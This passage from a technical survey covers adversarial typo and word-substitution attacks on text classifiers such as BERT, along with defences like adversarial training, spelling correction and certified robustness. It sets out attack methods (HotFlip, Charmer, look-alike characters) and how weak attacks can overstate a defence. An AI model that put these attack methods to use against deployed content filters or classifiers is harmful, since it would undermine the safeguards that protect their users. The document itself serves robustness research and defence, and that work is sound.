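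Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked each model on test text of the kind it was trained on, so the model trained on random edits apparently received sentences that already had a random edit in each word before the gradient-guided ones were added. Its drop from 32.62 to 13.60 therefore reflects both more edits and better-chosen ones. The drop still shows that a model that scores well on random typos can be vulnerable to an attacker.

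### Attacked texts made in advance

It takes less computation to attack the training texts once, add the results to the training set and retrain. Lei and colleagues did this with 20% of their training texts, using an attack that paraphrases sentences and then replaces words. The table gives accuracy under attack before and after retraining.

| Dataset | LSTM, before | LSTM, after | Convolutional, before | Convolutional, after |
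|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 16.5% | 32.7% | 35.4% | 40.0% |
| Spam | 31.1% | 50.1% | 48.6% | 54.2% |
| Yelp | 30.0% | 46.7% | 23.1% | 44.4% |

Accuracy on clean texts also rose in five of the six cases, by up to 1.3 points. The inner attack is stronger than a one-shot attack because it tests combinations of words, but it targets the old model and does not adapt to the new one.

Lei and colleagues do not say whether they ran the attack again on the retrained models, which could change what the table means. Texts that fool one model often fail on another, even when neither has any defence. Abad Rocamora and colleagues created attacked texts on one transformer and tried them on others. On AG's News, at most 9.77% of the texts also fooled the second model. If developers test a new model only on texts made for an old one, they could credit a defence with robustness that comes from the change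 of model.

### Training against a thorough search for one edit

Charmer doesn't rely on the gradient, but it takes much more computation. To use it in training, Abad Rocamora and colleagues limited it to one edit per text. Even with that limit, it takes about 1,330 forward passes for an average SST-2 sentence.

One experiment compared Charmer with TextGrad as the inner attack for training BERT, using one pass over SST-2 and five random starts. The training objective combined the usual loss with a penalty for giving different predictions on the clean and attacked texts. The word-level attack used for testing was TextFooler.

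| Inner attack | Clean accuracy | Character attack success | Word attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
| Charmer | 87.20% | 20.34% | 95.17% |
| TextGrad | 80.94% | 67.34% | 71.36% |

The character column almost certainly covers attacks with a single edit. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give a budget of one edit for training and the tests they ran during it, but no budget for these final figures. With up to ten edits, Charmer succeeded against the undefended model on every text, so 64.02% makes sense only for a smaller budget. The paper reports no results for the trained models at a larger budget.

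The fall to 20.34% is good evidence of resistance to one edit, because the search behind it is thorough, but weak evidence of resistance to two or three. On the undefended model, Charmer needed 1.47 edits on average. If one edit was enough for 64% of texts, the rest needed about 2.3 on average, so many texts that pass a one-edit test would fail after two or three edits.

Training on one kind of edit did not protect models against the other. The word attack was as successful as before on models trained on character edits. The character attack succeeded 67.34% of the time on models trained on TextGrad's word edits, compared with 64.02% without that training. This difference may be chance, since it is smaller than the standard deviation between runs (4.87 points).

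TextGrad training also lowered clean accuracy by more than 11 points. Bad labels may be one reason. TextGrad reports that 56.5% of its attacks change the meaning of the text, according to Abad Rocamora and colleagues. If an edit turns a positive review into a negative one and the trainer keeps the label "positive", the model learns the wrong answer. Part of the loss may also come from a difference in training schedules, since the undefended figures match those of a publicly available BERT model that may have been trained differently.

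More recent methods still often build the inner attack from single edits. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) adapts adversarial training to fine-tuning that changes only a small part of a model's weights. It considers every text z that differs from x by one character and picks the one with the highest

g · (E(z) − E(x))

where E gives the token embeddings and g is the gradient at the clean text. This is HotFlip's estimate applied to whole texts, which allows the edit to change how the text splits into tokens. It requires no run of the model for each candidate, so the extra computation is negligible. But the same study finds that character edits often move the embeddings far from the clean text, which is where a first-order estimate is least reliable.

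*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) instead processes several candidate texts per input in each forward pass. It applies character-level adversarial training to the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For systems that score texts, such as search engines' ranking models, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studies whether training against one family of attacks protects against others. The SST-2 results suggest that developers should not assume this protection.

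### Correcting the spelling first

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) put a word recogniser in front of an unchanged classifier. The recogniser is a recurrent network that takes a misspelled sentence and predicts the intended words. Its input for each word is the first letter, the last letter and the set of letters in between, so swapping two inner letters doesn't change it. They train the recogniser on random insertions, deletions, swaps and keyboard mistakes, and use a fallback rule for words outside its vocabulary.

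"Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition" reports that one well-chosen character edit lowered the accuracy of a BERT sentiment classifier from 90.3% to 45.8%. When a word recogniser corrected the text before it reached the classifier, accuracy under attack was 75%, better than with adversarial training or an ordinary spell checker.

Pruthi and colleagues also found that a more accurate recogniser does not always give a more robust classifier. Robustness depends on what they call sensitivity, roughly the number of different outputs an attacker can get from the recogniser by varying a word. Suppose one recogniser corrects 95 of the 100 possible typos in a word but turns the other five into five different wrong words, while another corrects only 90 but turns the other ten into the same neutral word. The first is more accurate but gives the attacker five wrong words to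 choose from instead of one.

*Robust Encodings* (2020), by Jones and colleagues, groups words that typos could turn into one another and gives each group a shared code, and the classifier trains on the codes. If every permitted typo of each word in a text has the same code as the original word, attackers can't change the classifier's input, however many words they edit. But different words may also share a code, so the classifier loses information. In tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues on SST-2, a BERT classifier reached 83.94% accuracy with shared codes, compared with 88.53% with the spelling corrector and 92.43% with neither defense.

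Both teams had tested their defences against attackers who followed the restrictive rules described earlier, which include protecting the first and last letters of each word and allowing only lowercase English letters. Protecting the first and last letters is sensible because people can usually read a word when those letters are intact, but it also greatly helps a recogniser that relies on them.

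Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked both defences with Charmer, first under all the rules and then with one rule removed at a time. The table shows success rates on SST-2.

| Rules | Spelling corrector | Shared codes |
|---|---|---|
| All rules | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Short words allowed | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| Repeated edits to a word allowed | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| Last letter allowed | 93.91% | 71.72% |
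| First letter allowed | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Any character allowed | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| No rules | 100% | 100% |

Without the rules, the model with the spelling corrector failed after an average of 1.28 edits, compared with 1.47 for the undefended model. A wrong correction can do more harm than the typo. When the attack replaced a letter of "charming" with a space, the corrector changed "ch rming" to "cold running". Both defences process a sentence word by word, so they treat a word split by a space as two unfamiliar fragments.

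### More edits or different edits

Against shared codes, the kind of edit mattered much more than the number of edits to a word. Allowing repeated edits raised the success rate by 4.5 points, while allowing other characters raised it by 97 points. This makes sense because the permitted typos of a word keep its code, and further typos of the same kind usually don't help the attack. A space or punctuation mark produces a string that the groups were not built to handle.

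Results on other datasets are similar. On MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the success rate against shared codes was 2.93% under all the rules, 9.81% with repeated edits and 96.63% with any character allowed.

The experiment changed how many edits one word could receive, not the total budget, so the total number of edits could still matter. For the spelling corrector, it seems to matter a great deal even under the rules. Pruthi and colleagues measured 75% accuracy against one edit, while Charmer's 70.34% success rate leaves an accuracy of about 26%, apparently with up to ten edits. The budget may not account for the whole gap, because the searches and models differ and Pruthi and colleagues also limited replacements to neighbouring keys.

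*Antares-Smaug* (2026) gives a more recent example of both effects, although it applies fixed changes rather than searching for the best ones. Replacing 10% of letters with Cyrillic look-alikes reduced a fine-tuned model's right answers by 5.7%, while replacing every letter that has a look-alike reduced them by 57%. Greek look-alikes at a rate of 30% reduced them by 11.8%, but placing invisible characters called variation selectors after 30% of the characters reduced them by 54%. The harmful changes were those that disrupted the tokens most, whether or not a reader could see them.

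In the experiments with the rules, allowing repeated edits on QNLI lowered Charmer's success against the spelling corrector from 43.05% to 42.51%. A perfect search could not have done worse with the extra option, because every attack allowed under the stricter rules was still available. The greedy search must have chosen a repeated edit on some texts and then missed an attack it had found under those rules. The difference is small, but it shows that even a thorough greedy search can make a defended model look more robust than it is.

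### How to test a defence

A test that uses a single limit on edits can rank defences in the wrong order. Suppose model A keeps 80% accuracy against one edit and 20% against three, while model B keeps 65% and 50%. A scores higher in a one-edit test, although B is much safer against an attacker who can make three edits. Developers should therefore plot accuracy against the edit limit, starting at zero.

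One run of greedy or beam search can produce the whole curve of accuracy against edit budget, because the early steps are the same whatever the budget. The developer records how many edits each text took to fail, and the accuracy at budget r is the share of texts that were correct at first and did not fail within r edits. A one-shot attack or a relaxation needs a separate run for each budget.

Starting the curve at zero also reveals defences that ruin the classifier. On RTE, the model defended with shared codes had only 48.74% accuracy on clean texts. The two labels are about equally common, so a model that always gave the same answer would score about 50%, and no attack could succeed against it. So although Charmer without any rules succeeded on only 65.93% of texts against shared codes, that isn't good evidence that the defence works.

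The strength of the search can matter as much as the budget. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, A2T lowered an undefended LSTM's accuracy to 38.56% and BAE to 24.95%, although each changed between 11% and 12% of the words. Testing the model only with A2T would therefore overestimate its accuracy under attack by nearly 14 points.

A useful set of attacks for a model trained on one-shot edits would include:

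- random edits with the same budget
- the one-shot attack used in training
- gradient-guided beam search
- a search that chooses among candidates by their measured loss.

If the one-shot attack does no more damage than random edits, the gradient may no longer be informative. If the last search does much more damage than the gradient-guided beam, training has probably made the model's gradient misleading. A text should count as robust only if every attack fails on it, because two attacks that each break 60% of texts could together break anywhere from 60% to 100%.

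Developers also need to attack the complete system, including the filter. A spelling corrector outputs whole words, so the classifier's gradient can't flow back through it to the characters. If a gradient attack fails for this reason, its failure isn't evidence that the defence works. Charmer avoids the problem by running the corrector and classifier together on each candidate text.

The gradient is still useful when a corrector filters the input. A tester can run the corrector on each candidate edit and use the classifier's gradient to score the word it outputs as (e_new − e_old) · h. This takes many runs of the corrector but only one forward and one backward pass of the classifier. The tester can then measure the true loss for the best candidates. If an edit changes the corrections of several words, the tester has to add up their scores, and the sum may be inaccurate because the changes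 can interact.

Attackers do not have to follow the rules that a defence assumes, so it makes sense to drop the rules one at a time, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues did. But some rules protect the text's meaning. In one of Charmer's attacks on an undefended MNLI model, a single edit turned "are not able to be searched" into "are Got able to be searched". The rule about short words would have blocked this edit, after which a reader may no longer see a negation.

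Human readers have to label the texts that fooled the defended model. Earlier checks on an undefended model are not enough, because a defended model usually takes more edits to fool, and those edits make the text harder to read. The readers should also label the unedited versions, to show how well they do the task without the edits.

The human test by Lei and colleagues illustrates why. Five people labelled original and attacked texts, and the majority label was right for 100% of the attacked Yelp reviews, 80% of the emails and 50% of the news items. With two labels, 50% is no better than guessing. Lei and colleagues say that people did about as well on the original texts, so spotting fake news was probably too hard for the readers, and their answers are weak evidence of whether the edits kept the meaning. The percentages are also very imprecise, because each person saw only 30 attacked texts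 across the three datasets.

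## Checking attacks against exhaustive search and proofs

For small edit budgets, developers can measure robust accuracy exactly by running the model on every permitted text. For larger budgets, they can sometimes prove, without running the model on each one, that no permitted text changes the prediction.

### Bounds from above and below

Accuracy after an attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate gives a lower bound. It is a proof that no permitted set of edits changes the model's prediction on a given text. Certified accuracy is the share of texts that the model classifies correctly and that also have a certificate. A text without one may still be safe, since the method of proof may just be too weak. So:

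certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy after attack ≤ clean accuracy

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 texts right, an attack breaks 300 of those, and a proof shows that 400 others are robust. The robust accuracy is then between 40% and 60%. A better attack or proof could settle the remaining 200 texts, and an exhaustive search would give the exact figure.

### How many texts there are to try

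Suppose a text has 100 characters, the attacker can replace each with one neighbouring key, and the budget is three flips. The number of possible texts, including the original, is:

1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751

A machine that classifies 10,000 texts a second can check them all in 17 seconds. If the attacker can use any of 59 other characters at each position, there are about 3.3 × 10¹⁰ texts, and checking them all for this one input takes 38 days.

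Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, kept the number of texts to check manageable by allowing one neighbouring key per character, or a short list of synonyms per word. The table shows the largest number they had to check for any one input.

| Model | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, words | 49 | 674 | 5,136 |
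| SST, characters | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 |
| AG's News, characters | 722 | 260,282 | not run |

The character counts follow the formula above. The largest SST case has 205 replaceable characters, and the largest news item has 721. Three flips in that news item would give about 62 million texts.

### What HotFlip missed

Huang and colleagues trained small convolutional classifiers in four ways: ordinary training on clean texts only, training with added random permitted edits, training with added edits chosen by HotFlip, and verifiable training, which uses interval bounds (explained in the next part). They measured accuracy on clean texts, after a HotFlip attack, and after an exhaustive search, allowing up to three flips for SST and two for AG's News.

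| Model | Training | Clean | After HotFlip | Exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, characters | Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| | Random edits | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| | HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| | Verifiable | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| SST, words | Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| | Random edits | 85.4% | 72.7% | 71.6% |
| | HotFlip | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| | Verifiable | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
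| AG's News, characters | Ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| | Random edits | 88.4% | 77.5% | 72.0% |
| | HotFlip | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| | Verifiable | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

The gap is largest for the SST character model trained against HotFlip. Its accuracy under HotFlip was 74.9%, but only 25.8% of texts were safe from every set of three typos, a difference of 49.1 points. About two in three of the texts classified correctly under HotFlip could therefore be misclassified after a different set of three typos.

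Training against HotFlip seems to have made HotFlip a much worse test. On the ordinary SST character model, exhaustive search broke 69.5% of all texts and HotFlip broke 43.3%, so HotFlip found a successful attack for 62% of the breakable texts. On the model trained against it, HotFlip found one for under 8% of the breakable texts. We would expect this if training had made the model's gradient less useful for finding harmful edits, as well as making the model resist some of them.

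The same did not happen on AG's News, where HotFlip found attacks for 58% of the breakable texts with the ordinary model and 56% with the one trained against it. Each text had more permitted typos, but the budget was smaller, and news topics probably depend less on any one word than sentiment does. For word replacements, where there were few synonyms to choose from, HotFlip came within about two points of the exact figure in every case.

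Huang and colleagues list some attacks that HotFlip missed. In a review containing "you 've seen them a million times", changing "seen" to "sern" turned the prediction from negative to positive. Changing "your" to "tour" flipped another review's prediction. At the word level, replacing "provides" with "gives" or "loudly" with "aloud" changed the prediction.

Each of these attacks needs a single edit, so interactions between edits can't explain why HotFlip missed them. The sentence with "seen" has 26 letters and so only 26 permitted single flips. There was little reason to rely on the gradient, since running the model on all 26 would have found the attack.

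### Interval bounds on a small layer

Interval bound propagation computes a range for each value inside the network, wide enough to cover all permitted texts. If the correct label scores highest even under the worst combination of values in these ranges, the text has a certificate.

In a small example, a classifier has two hidden units with values 2 and 1 on the original text. The margin, meaning the correct label's score minus the wrong label's, is the first unit minus the second, so it is 1. The prediction is right while the margin is above 0. Two flips are possible, at different positions. Flip A lowers both units by 0.4, and flip B raises the first by 0.2 and the second by 0.3.

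For a budget of one edit, the calculation is:

1. Run each text with a single flip through the first layer. Flip A gives 1.6 and 0.6, and flip B gives 2.2 and 1.3.
2. Record the lowest and highest value of each unit, including the original text. The ranges are 1.6 to 2.2 and 0.6 to 1.3.
3. Apply the ReLU to both ends of each range. All the values are positive, so nothing changes.
4. Combine the ends that make the margin smallest, using the low end where a unit has a positive weight and the high end where it has a negative one. This gives 1.6 − 1.3 = 0.3.

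The result is above 0, so no single edit can change the prediction. The true minimum is 0.9, from flip B, so the bound is valid but loose.

For a budget of two, the method doubles the change from each single flip instead of running the text with both flips. This gives 1.2 and 0.2 for A, and 2.4 and 1.6 for B. The text with both flips has the values 1.8 and 0.9, exactly halfway between these two points, so the ranges must include it. This works because the effects of flips at different positions add up in the first layer, before the ReLU. For a budget of r, the method multiplies each change by r, and the number of texts it has to run stays the same.

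The new ranges are 1.2 to 2.4 and 0.2 to 1.6, so the lowest margin they allow is 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4, and the certificate fails. But the true minimum is still 0.9. The bound combines the low value from A with the high value from B, although no text has both. Computing the margin at each of the two doubled points instead gives 1.0 and 0.8, both positive.

In this example the bound is 1 − 0.7r, so each extra edit in the budget lowers it by 0.7, even if the real edits have a smaller effect. The bound gets looser in deeper networks because each layer computes its ranges from the loose ranges of the layer before. Huang and colleagues used only one convolutional layer followed by a few simple layers, and they expect looser bounds for deeper models.

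The bounds are very loose for normally trained models. Verifiable training therefore adds a second loss, computed from the worst case the bounds allow, in which the correct label gets its lowest score and every other label gets its highest. The weight on this loss rises from zero to three quarters during training. Training with this loss tightens the bounds, which lowers clean accuracy by 5.6 points for SST characters, 3.1 for SST words and 1.9 for AG's News.

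The verifiably trained models had the highest accuracy under exhaustive search in all three settings. On SST with character edits, it was 73.1%, compared with 25.8% after HotFlip training. Interval bounds also proved nearly as many news items safe as exhaustive search did, using two passes through most of the network instead of up to 260,282 full passes.

Flips between more distant embeddings also give wider ranges. When Huang and colleagues switched to counter-fitted embeddings, which place synonyms closer together, they could certify up to 33.2% more texts, even with ordinary training.

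### Searching some edits and bounding others

Interval bounds of this kind require every permitted text to have the same length, so they can't handle insertions or deletions. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) combines these bounds with search in a training method called A3T.

A3T searches over some of the permitted edits and computes bounds for the rest. For characters, it searches over swaps, deletions and insertions, and bounds replacements by neighbouring keys. For words, it searches over duplicated words and deleted stop words, and bounds synonym replacements. At each training step, it takes two adversarial texts from the search, computes interval bounds for all further replacements in each, and trains on the higher of the two losses.

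That loss may be below the true worst case if the search missed a harmful deletion, or above it if the ranges were loose. A3T therefore doesn't produce certificates, and Zhang and colleagues measured its robustness by exhaustive search.

The number of possible edit combinations limited what they could test. Even one replacement and up to four deletions in a 300-character text would give over 20 billion possibilities. On AG's News they allowed up to two edits of each kind, but only within the first 30 or 35 characters. On SST-2 they allowed one character edit of each kind anywhere in the text, or two word edits of each kind.

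The table shows exhaustive accuracy. The last two columns differ in whether A3T used HotFlip or tried every option in the searched group.

| Permitted edits | Ordinary | HotFlip training | A3T, HotFlip | A3T, full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News: swap, replace | 60.1% | 84.9% | 86.4% | 86.8% |
| AG's News: delete, replace | 62.5% | 82.7% | 85.7% | 86.2% |
| AG's News: insert, replace | 59.0% | 82.6% | 85.5% | 86.5% |
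| SST-2 words: delete, synonym | 64.4% | 68.3% | 70.2% | 71.2% |
| SST-2 words: duplicate, synonym | 47.9% | 56.0% | 57.7% | 62.7% |
| SST-2 words: all three | 42.4% | 51.0% | 55.1% | 59.8% |
| SST-2 characters: swap, replace | 23.0% | 34.8% | 35.2% | 48.7% |
| SST-2 characters: delete, replace | 25.8% | 38.0% | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| SST-2 characters: insert, replace | 24.4% | 33.4% | 44.7% | 55.2% |

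(The 48.7% is probably a misprint for 38.7%, which fits the gain of 15.7 points printed beside it and the averages in the paper.)

A3T with full search did best in every row. It lowered clean accuracy only slightly on AG's News, but by 2.5 to 6.8 points on SST-2. A3T with HotFlip did worse than plain HotFlip training in one case, character deletions and replacements on SST-2, so adding bounds doesn't always help when the search is weak.

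HotFlip again overestimated the robustness of models trained against it. With one insertion and one replacement allowed on SST-2, one such model kept 70.4% accuracy under HotFlip but 33.4% under exhaustive search, a difference of 37 points.

Zhang and colleagues also tried bounding everything, which is possible for swaps and replacements because neither changes the length. On AG's News this gave 86.9% exhaustive accuracy, about the same as A3T. On SST-2 it gave 47.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 77.0% with ordinary training to 58.8%. They describe the 47.0% as much lower than A3T's results, but it is higher than the 35.2% in their table for A3T with HotFlip. Bounding everything may have made the model more robust but much less accurate on clean inputs.

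### Certificates for edit distance from a Lipschitz bound

For certificates that cover insertions and deletions, Abad Rocamora and colleagues compute a number G, the most that one character edit can change the margin on any text. This is a Lipschitz constant with respect to edit distance. It gives the certified distance directly:

certified distance = margin / G, rounded down

With a margin of 2.7 and G = 1, no pair of edits can change the prediction. If there are several wrong labels, the smallest of their results applies.

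The bound holds however strongly the edits interact. An attacker can reach any text at distance r through r single edits, and each edit lowers the margin by at most G, so together they lower it by at most rG. An edit may do more harm after another edit than alone, but G already allows for the worst case at every step. This also makes the bound loose, because few real texts allow the worst possible edit r times in a row.

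Abad Rocamora and colleagues compute G for a convolutional network by multiplying together a bound for each layer. The first bound is the largest change that one edit can make to the sequence of character embeddings. Each convolution can multiply a difference by at most the total size of its filters, and the output layer can multiply it by at most the difference between the weights for the two labels. Dividing each layer by its bound during training keeps G at 1 or below.

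They used Charmer to attack models with one convolutional layer. The table gives the results at edit distances 1 and 2 for the version of each model with the highest certified accuracy at distance 2. IMDB contains film reviews, and Fake-News contains news articles.

| Dataset | Clean | Attack, 1 | Exhaustive, 1 | Certified, 1 | Attack, 2 | Certified, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 74.80% | 62.20% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 46.47% | 13.93% |
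| SST-2 | 69.69% | 45.26% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 26.11% | 1.83% |
| IMDB | 69.57% | 61.17% | 61.00% | 28.73% | 52.20% | 6.80% |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 92.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 79.33% | 75.33% |

At distance 1, Charmer came within 0.2 points of the exhaustive result on every dataset. So a search that measures the true loss can be almost exact for single edits, at least on these small models. At distance 2, exhaustive search took too long, so the robust accuracy on AG's News could be anywhere between 13.93% and 46.47%.

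The Fake-News figures in the table come from only 50 articles. On 1,000 articles, one version of the model had 95.90% clean accuracy and the following certified accuracy:

| Edit distance | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 88.93% | 75.97% | 38.50% | 15.83% | 7.47% | 4.27% |

Longer texts were generally easier to certify, which may be why this dataset did so well.

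The certificate takes less than 0.02 seconds per text. Interval bounds certified more of the IMDB reviews at distance 1 (47.30% for the model in the table). But when insertions and deletions were allowed, they took slightly longer than exhaustive search and did not work beyond distance 1.

Keeping G at 1 sharply lowered clean accuracy on held-out SST-2 sentences, from 86.1% to 89.0% with ordinary training down to 62.8% to 66.6%. Always predicting the more common label would score 55.7%. Without the constraint, however, certified accuracy was zero. Adding layers lowered both clean and certified accuracy. The method doesn't cover transformers, whose attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant in general.

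### Certificates from randomly deleted words

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, obtain a certificate without analysing the network. They delete most of the words in a text at random, classify what is left, repeat this many times and take a vote. The certificate applies to the result of the vote, so the underlying model can be a transformer. They used RoBERTa, which they first retrained on texts with deleted words.

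Suppose each word has a 90% chance of deletion and an attacker replaces r words. The chance that one run deletes all the replaced words is 0.9ʳ, and what remains is then the same as it would have been for the original text. The correct label's share of the vote can therefore fall by at most 1 − 0.9ʳ, and a rival's share can rise by at most the same amount. The prediction is safe if:

lead over the runner-up > 2(1 − 0.9ʳ)

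Replacing five words can reduce the lead by at most 82 percentage points, and replacing six by at most 94. A prediction with a lead of 92 points is therefore certified against up to five replacements. An insertion or deletion weakens the bound no more than a replacement does, so the certificate also covers any mix of up to five insertions, deletions and replacements.

Even a unanimous vote can certify a prediction against changes to at most three words at a deletion rate of 80%, six at 90% and 13 at 95%. A higher rate makes larger certificates possible but leaves fewer words in the model's input.

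The table gives clean accuracy and the median certified distance, counted in words. Spam-assassin contains emails, while LUN and SatNews contain reliable and unreliable news.

| Dataset | Words deleted | Clean, ordinary | Clean, CERT-ED | Median certified distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 80% | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 |
| IMDB | 90% | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 |
| Spam-assassin | 90% | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 |
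| LUN | 90% | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 |
| SatNews | 95% | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 |

These medians also give a rough certified accuracy. On AG's News, at least half the texts have a certified distance of 2 or more, and at most 6.67% are misclassified. So certified accuracy at two words is at least 43%, far above the Lipschitz method's 13.93% at two characters.

The word-level guarantee also covers more texts in most respects, because any number of typos inside one word counts as one replacement. The exception is adding or removing a space, which splits or joins words and so counts as two word edits. A certified distance of two words therefore covers any single character edit, but not two spaces added in different words.

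CERT-ED's certificates are also weaker because they rely on a sample of votes, so each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. The method needs 1,000 runs of the model for a prediction and another 4,000 for the certificate, compared with a single run for the Lipschitz bound.

That extra computation also slows attacks. Huang, Marchant and colleagues reduced the vote to 100 runs to save time, and counted any attack that hadn't finished after ten minutes as a failure. Even so, Clare, an attack that replaces, inserts and merges words, ran out of time on every SatNews article. Accuracy therefore stayed at 93.20%, the same as on clean texts, which shows only that the attack was too slow.
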